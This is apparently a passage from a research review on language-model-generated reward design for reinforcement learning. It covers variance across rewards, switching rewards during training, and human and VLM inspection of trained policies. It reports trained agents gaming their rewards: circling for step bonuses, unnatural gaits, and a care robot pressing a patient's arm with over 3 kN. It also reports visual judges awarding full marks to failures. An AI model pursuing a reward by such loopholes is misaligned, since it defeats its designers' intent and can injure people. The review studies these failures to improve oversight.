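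Suppose that 60% of rewards teach a task perfectly, 40% don't teach it at all, and success rates for runs on the same reward have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance between rewards is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the variance between runs on the same reward is 0.1² = 0.01, so differences between rewards account for 0.24 / 0.25 = 96% of the total. If every reward worked, the overall standard deviation would fall from 50 points to 10, whereas removing all variation between runs on the same reward would only lower it to 49.

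To estimate the real shares, the researchers trained agents on five one-shot rewards with the same five seeds, 25 runs per task. Five noisy runs give slightly different averages even for equally good rewards, so the estimate subtracts the amount expected from noise:

variance between rewards = (MS_reward − MS_residual) / 5

MS_reward is five times the variance of the five reward averages, and MS_residual measures the scatter that neither the reward nor the seed explains. The last column of the table is the sum of the seed and residual shares.

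| Task | Between rewards (95% interval) | Within training |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100%) | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90%) | 50% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19% (0–70%) | 81% |
| Hopper (hopping robot) | 7% (0–63%) | 93% |

Five rewards are a small sample, and only the interval for DoorKey-8×8 is narrow enough to support a conclusion. A simpler test on that task supports the same conclusion. Training on one reward with ten seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while training on ten rewards with one seed gave 47.5 points. A study that trained agents on a single generated reward with ten seeds would report very stable results, even though the same model might produce a reward that fails on the next request.

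Refinement works on the first part of the variance, because it replaces bad rewards with better ones. It doesn't control the random starting weights of the agent's network or the random actions the agent tries, which make two runs on the same reward differ. Even if refinement made every Hopper reward equally good, the standard deviation would fall by only about 4%, so longer training or a different algorithm would be a better investment. (The split isn't perfectly clean. A reward that guides the agent well can also make it less dependent on luck, which lowers the second part.)

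The main results follow the same pattern. Refinement reduced the standard deviation from 47.3 points to 3.0 on DoorKey-8×8, but only from 37.1 to 28.5 on KeyCorridor.

### Counting the test runs

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* also measures convergence speed directly, as the number of episodes an agent needs to reach 80% success. On both DoorKey tasks, agents with refined rewards reached that level in fewer episodes than agents with hand-written ones. However, the count starts after refinement, so it excludes up to 1,500 episodes of test runs.

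Suppose that an agent needs 800 episodes with the refined reward and 1,500 with the hand-written one. Training is almost twice as fast with the refined reward, but the test runs bring its total to 2,300 episodes. The refined reward would save episodes overall only after three training runs. The test runs still take little computation, equal to half of one full training run, compared with 40 full runs for most searches in BIRD.

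On the smaller DoorKey, one or two test runs were often enough. Refinement stops when a test agent succeeds 95% of the time, and someone who needs only a policy could keep that agent. The study discards it and trains a new one from scratch, which makes the comparison cleaner but wastes the test run.

On DoorKey-8×8, the benefit over one-shot rewards is more in whether the agent learns the task at all than in how fast it learns. An agent that has to keep a bad reward may never reach 80%.

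### Testing rewards on a weak policy

Short test runs save compute, but they only show how a reward affects an agent early in training. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examine when such results can be trusted. They pause training, make several copies of the agent, and briefly train each copy on a different reward. Then they score all the copies by the same measure. The copies start with identical skills, so early luck can't favour one reward.

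Their main task is FrankaCabinet, the cabinet-opening task that distorted several averages in earlier sections. They compared three hand-built rewards at four points in training, repeating each comparison. They counted a result as reliable if the same reward won at least 75% of the repeats and its lead was clearly above 0.01. The table labels the rewards A, B and C and shows which won most often.

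| Updates before the test | 50-update test | 100-update test | 200-update test | 400-update test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A | A | A | A |
| 1,000 | B | C | C, reliable | C, reliable |
| 1,500 | B, reliable | B, reliable | C | C, reliable |
| 2,000 | B | B | C | C |

After 500 updates, reward A won most often, but its average lead never exceeded 0.016. An agent that can barely touch the cabinet scores close to zero under any reward. Other rewards did better in later comparisons, so committing to A early would have been a mistake.

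Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings become informative once the policy is competent enough, but their results are mixed. None of the comparisons at 2,000 updates counted as reliable, and at 1,500 updates two reliable results contradict each other, with B winning the shorter tests and C the longest. Test length seems to matter as much as the policy's competence.

On this task, the tests always identified the best of three or five candidate rewards, but they identified the best of ten only half the time. Eureka chooses among 16 candidates per round, although it trains each policy for much longer.

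An earlier method, *ORSO* (2024), also chooses among rewards during training, and trains less with those that fall behind. It has a proven bound on regret, the total shortfall compared with the best possible policy. The proof assumes that the agent with the best reward is never behind the others in total performance and improves steadily. Both assumptions may fail on a task like FrankaCabinet, where the leading reward changes and agents often lose what they have learned.

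### Changing the reward during training

If one reward works better early in training and another works better later, switching between them might work better than using either throughout. Wu and colleagues trained agents on FrankaCabinet with a dense reward for the first 50 updates, then with a reward closer to the real task. They compared this with using the second reward from the start, running eight seeds for each. Peak success is the highest score an agent reached at any time.

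| Training | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Second reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Second reward throughout, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Switch after 50 updates | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Switch after 100 updates | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The extra training in the second row uses as much compute as the comparisons between copies would use. It closes about 70% of the gap in peak success, so the timed switch has only a small advantage on that measure. The switch had the higher peak in just five of the eight seeds, and the difference could easily be due to chance (paired test, p = 0.305).

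The gain in final success is more interesting, because extra training did not reproduce it. Agents that used one reward throughout lost about 90% of their peak performance by the end. Those that switched lost a little under 60%, which is still a serious failure of stability within a training run. In another experiment in the same study, agents that appear to have made the same switch peaked at only 0.185, below the agents that never switched, but their final success was 0.120. The benefit for retention therefore appeared in both experiments, but the benefit for the peak appeared in only one.

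The comparisons between copies don't explain why 50 updates was a good time to switch. The comparisons gave no reliable result before 1,000 updates, if the study counts both in the same units. Wu and colleagues chose the schedule by its performance on three seeds and confirmed it on five others, where it reached a peak of 0.394.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with two sets of rewards written by a language model. In the set with minimal filtering, the early switch raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639. In the set that people had lightly edited, it raised peak success from 0.145 to 0.207, but never switching did best on the three seeds used to choose a schedule. They conclude that no schedule is best for every set of generated rewards. The early switch had the higher average over all eight seeds in both sets, so the better evidence for their conclusion comes from other tasks.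 Agents reached the maximum score at balancing a ball with or without a switch, and failed at stacking cubes either way.

Switching rewards during training is risky because PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return. A new reward makes those predictions wrong, and the policy learns from bad estimates until the critic adjusts. Wu and colleagues tried to ease the transition by using the old critic's predictions as a potential, but final success was only 0.036. Starting with a fresh critic gave 0.142 in a switch after 500 updates, but the critic's estimates swung much more. Letting a program decide during training when to switch worked worst, with peak success between 0.05 and 0.11.

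Frequent changes to the reward can do more damage than a single switch. Li (2026), in *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, trained PPO agents to divide bandwidth among the 19 beams of a simulated satellite while the traffic pattern changed. The system carried 342 megabits per second with almost constant reward weights. It carried 103 with weights tuned to each traffic pattern, which changed about every 200 steps, and the standard deviation across eight seeds was 97. When a fine-tuned language model adjusted the weights during training, the system carried 45.

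Li concludes that keeping the reward steady matters more than choosing the best weights. The comparison can't quite establish this, because the two sets of weights also differed in size. The penalty for switching beams never exceeded 0.042 in the steady set but was 0.96 for one traffic pattern in the tuned set. A cleaner test would hold the tuned weights constant. Changing the weights also isn't always harmful, since on familiar traffic a small network that changed them only five times did about as well as fixed weights.

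Algorithms that learn from stored experience have a further problem, which Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learn from up to 5,000 stored episodes, each with the reward it earned at the time. When a language model changes the reward weights, the stored rewards stay the same, so the agents learn from thousands of episodes scored by different rules.

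Keddouri and colleagues tested this on teams of agents that had to spread out and cover a set of landmarks. A language model set the weights of a potential, which added only about 5% to the size of the task's own reward. Over five seeds, the teams succeeded 74.4% of the time without shaping, 15.2% when the weights changed freely, and 86.7% when each update moved the weights only part of the way to their new values. The paper partly attributes the failures to losing the guarantee for potential-based shaping, because terms computed with different weights no longer cancel. But if the weights change only between episodes, as the description suggests, the terms within each episode still cancel, so the outdated rewards in memory are the likelier cause.

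The harm also depended on the task. In a foraging game that agents almost never solved without shaping, any shaping helped, and success reached 95.9% with gradual updates.

An offline designer avoids these problems as long as each agent trains from scratch on one fixed reward. RDA and the two ERA recipes don't meet this condition, because they continue training the best policy so far on a new reward. PPO does not retain old rewards for long, but a critic carried over from the previous round would start with the wrong predictions. A reward could then score badly because of the switch, even if a new agent would have learned well from it.

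## Unstated objectives and inspection of trained behaviour

An agent can learn quickly and steadily from a generated reward and still behave in a way its designer would reject. Task scores often don't reflect this, so a few research groups have had people or vision-language models watch the trained policies.

### Two kinds of hidden objective

The claim that language models uncover hidden objectives can mean two things. The hidden objective may be an unstated aim, which the designer has but never writes down. For example, someone who wants a robot arm to lift a cube also wants it to leave the table undamaged, but would hardly think to mention it. The hidden objective may also be an unintended one, which a policy in effect pursues because the reward allows it, such as the step bonus that an agent collected by walking in circles.

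Unstated aims and unintended objectives often occur together. If a reward function scores only package delivery, careful handling is an unstated aim, and the unintended objective is to deliver the package by any means, including throwing it. An engineer can read the reward code to see whether it has a term for handling, but has to watch the trained policy to find out what it has learned to do, because a reward with all the right terms can still have weights that make throwing the package score higher.

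### Can a language model supply unstated aims?

Cai and colleagues credit language models with "capturing nuanced trade-offs and important objectives". Hazra and colleagues reason from Polanyi's paradox, which is that people know more than they can tell. They argue that a language model has learned from a vast amount of text about how people drive, walk and handle things, so it might be able to write down what a designer can't.

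The best example is the package task for RDA, the system that judges policies from video. Lee and colleagues told the humanoid to maintain contact with the package but didn't mention hands. GPT-5 split the instruction into seven subtasks, one of which was to place both hands on the rear face of the box, a detail that most people would take for granted. When a trained policy leaned on the box with its torso instead, RDA treated this as a fault and revised the reward.

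That shows it can happen, but not how often. In the network studies, the added terms mostly served aims the researchers had already stated, as with the term for distance to the worst-served user in the drone study by Li and colleagues.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka*, which extends Eureka to real robots, that a robot can often score higher in simulation by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. A search that keeps the highest-scoring reward therefore favours rewards without safety terms, such as a penalty on motor torque. It may discard such a penalty even if the language model included one in the first round.

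The most direct test uses human preferences. Hazra and colleagues ran REvolve and Eureka on three simulated tasks, each method with and without human feedback during the search. In the runs with feedback, ten people per round each compared 20 pairs of clips, for a total of 1,400 comparisons over seven rounds. A new group then compared the best policies from each method. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings, which all started at 1500.

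| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid running | Robot hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automated | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automated | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert's reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The automated versions had no human feedback, so their lead over the expert's reward is a rough measure of what the language model contributes. Automated Eureka leads by only 14 to 28 points, which is close to nothing, since a single win between two equally rated policies moves them 32 points apart. Automated REvolve leads by 107 to 132 points, which means that viewers should prefer its policy to the expert's about two times out of three. Human feedback raised the ratings of both systems on all three tasks, by 46 to 123 points, so people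 seem to have contributed something that the language model had not.

It is less clear what the unstated objectives contributed. Viewers may prefer a policy simply because it is more competent, and human feedback also raised scores on hand-written task measures. In driving, the automated versions used a score that covered collisions, speed and distance, so those aims were stated. An aim without a checkbox on the feedback form could only affect which clip the judges preferred. The searches also used just two seeds.

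High ratings do not guarantee safe driving either. REvolve's policy was rated within 11 points of the human driver. But when Hazra and colleagues trained new policies on the same reward in busier traffic, their episodes lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps, while the human driver completed all 1,000. Eureka's policies lasted 99 steps and the expert's 71. The researchers suspect that the policy's vision network sometimes missed oncoming cars. Viewers judging a short clip of driving on a quieter road are unlikely to notice such a weakness.

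### What human raters saw

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares benchmark scores with human judgement. Two of its authors watched 257 clips of policies from the searches in BIRD, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected) on five-point scales. Their ratings correlated more strongly for completion (0.83) than for naturalness (0.54), but they had both rated only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness.

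The table compares completion ratings with scores, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. The correlation is based on rankings, so it is 1 if the clips have the same order by rating and by score.

| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average completion rating | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
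| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench have opposite causes. On the Assistax care tasks, raters were more generous than the score. They saw the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away for raters to see whether the tool touched the right place.

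On HumanoidBench, the score was the benchmark's reference reward, which rewards the right posture and forward speed. It missed something the raters looked for, since they did not regard the movement they saw as walking or crawling. They gave nearly every humanoid clip a low mark, and ratings that vary so little are limited in how closely they can follow any score.

Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, giving them at most 2 points out of 5. Some of the robots flailed their limbs frantically. The high scores did not make the movement worse, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were at the bottom of the scale and low-scoring policies looked just as strange.

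These human-written reference rewards can also be hacked. To check whether the strange gaits were an accident of training, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring learned policies. The reward multiplies terms for posture, speed and low effort, and apparently a robot can satisfy all of them without a recognisable gait. Searches that ranked their rewards by this score favoured whatever behaviour it did not penalise.

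The study can't show whether generated rewards lead to less natural behaviour than hand-written ones, because every clip came from a search and there was no comparison group trained on the reference rewards. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, only 11 (15%) had low naturalness ratings.

The most worrying policy controlled a robot that scratches a patient's itch. The policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. It scored poorly on a second reward that Assistax provides to represent human preferences.

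The reference reward for this task does include terms for contact force. They didn't rule out such a policy, possibly because the return is a sum over 1,000 steps. A robot that earns 1 per step and loses 10 for a single dangerous press still keeps 99% of its return. A limit that the robot must never exceed needs a check on the highest force, which a sum or an average can hide.

### Success that ignores the instruction

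Lee and colleagues tested whether policies follow the whole instruction by comparing RDA with Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. GPT-5 wrote the rewards for both systems. The only rater was GPT-4.1, which watched the final policies and rated how well they followed the instruction. The researchers rescaled this rating to between 0 and 1 and call it alignment.

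On the tabletop tasks, RDA scored slightly higher on both alignment (0.95 against 0.87) and success (0.90 against 0.87). On the humanoid tasks, its alignment was much higher (0.70 against 0.47) but its success rate was lower (0.42 against 0.52). These figures are averages, and results differed greatly between tasks, as a selection from Lee and colleagues shows.

| Task | RDA alignment | RDA success | Eureka alignment | Eureka success |
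|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a peg upright | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Deliver a package | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Plug in a charger | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Basketball layup | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The peg-lifting and package tasks are the best evidence that success rate alone isn't enough. Both systems succeed almost every time, so a search guided by success rate would have little left to improve, but GPT-4.1 rated Eureka's policies much lower on how closely they followed the instruction. In peg insertion, by contrast, Eureka did better on both measures.

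After the second round, RDA's policies already succeeded every time on the package task, but their alignment was only 0.30. In the example where the robot leaned on the box, the rewards for moving the box forward had outweighed the reward for hand contact. GPT-5 therefore multiplied the forward reward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If one hand scores 1 and the other 0, the average is 0.5 but the lower score is 0, so pushing with one hand or with the chest no longer earns any forward reward. Alignment rose to 0.68 over the remaining rounds.

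To find out which part of RDA helped, Lee and colleagues added its features to Eureka one by one on the package and charger tasks. Analysing the recordings made the biggest difference, raising alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the instruction into subtasks then raised alignment only to 0.84. (They report that it also raised success to 1.00, but their separate results for the two tasks average 0.83.)

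The researchers attribute the improvement to visual feedback, but the model that analyses the recordings also receives the value of each reward term over time. It gave the leaning robot half marks for hand contact, citing contact values of 0.14 and 0.25. The experiment does not separate the effect of the images from that of these numbers.

### What a video leaves out

The charger and basketball results show the limits of a visual judge. The simulator counts the charger as plugged in only if it is within 5 millimetres and about 11 degrees of the target. GPT-4.1 gave RDA's policies full marks although a third of their attempts failed. It also gave full marks to basketball policies that never succeeded, despite being prompted to do so only for videos in which the robot achieves every goal. Lee and colleagues found that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw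 it. Without the basketball task, RDA's lead in alignment on the humanoid tasks shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

Force is even harder to judge, because a tool resting on an arm can look much like one pressing hard enough to injure it. Speed is visible only if the frames are close together, since a robot can flail its arms between two frames and look steady in both. In BIRD, the judge received 20 frames per episode, or about one every 50 steps in a 1,000-step episode. A dangerous press that lasts ten steps has only about a one-in-five chance of appearing in any of them.

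*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that on high-scoring clips, the completion ratings of its judge, Claude Opus 5, differed from the benchmark score by 0.42 on average, almost twice as much as on other clips. Human ratings differed by about 0.23 at every score level. A search that relies on such a judge may therefore get worse at choosing between policies as they improve. Both comparisons assume that the benchmark score is correct, which is doubtful for the humanoids.

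### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to give the judge measurements as well as images, such as the robot's speed when the task is about speed. In the Gran Turismo study, driving data brought the judge's choices closer to people's. RDA's judge, however, reads the terms of the generated reward, so if the code calculates hand contact wrongly, the judge gets the same wrong number. Raw measurements, such as force in newtons, avoid this problem, but they still cover only the quantities that someone thought to record.

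A designer can also state the constraints in the task description. Ma and colleagues included an instruction in DrEureka's prompt to ask for stable, smooth motion and other desirable properties of the task. They preferred this to adding penalties to a finished reward, because too large a penalty can make a robot too cautious to do its job. Without the instruction, policies ran fast in simulation but failed on the real robot.

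With DrEureka's full method, a real four-legged robot walked 34% faster and 20% farther than with a human-designed set-up. The language model also chose how much to vary friction, mass and other physical properties during training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone. Speed and distance are only indirect measures of safety, although falling would limit how far the robot walks.

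An instruction of this kind depends on the designer remembering to include it. It also influences only what the language model writes, because DrEureka still selects the reward whose policy has the highest task score in simulation. To enforce a limit on the force against a patient's arm, the search would have to reject every policy that exceeds it, whatever its score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hypothesises that without such changes to the objective or the feedback, stronger reward designers will widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour, but its experiments do not test this.

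Human review can catch mistakes in the evaluation itself. In BIRD, the vision-language model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the task's outcome. The researchers noticed this only when people watched the clips, and they then re-rendered the clips from better angles. But people can't see force in a video either, and human review is expensive.

Asking people to recheck only the ratings they were unsure of would save time but may not work, because ratings that BIRD's raters gave with low confidence were about as close to the score as those given with medium confidence. High-confidence ratings were somewhat closer, but the differences are too small to be sure of.

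For safety-critical systems, Su and colleagues recommend human approval of every change to the reward, along with automatic checks for safety violations, restricted code templates and extensive tests in simulation. The reviewer needs to see recordings of the trained policy and the highest force it applied as well as the code, because someone reading a weighted sum of distances and forces could hardly predict that a robot trained on it would press on an arm with 3 kN.
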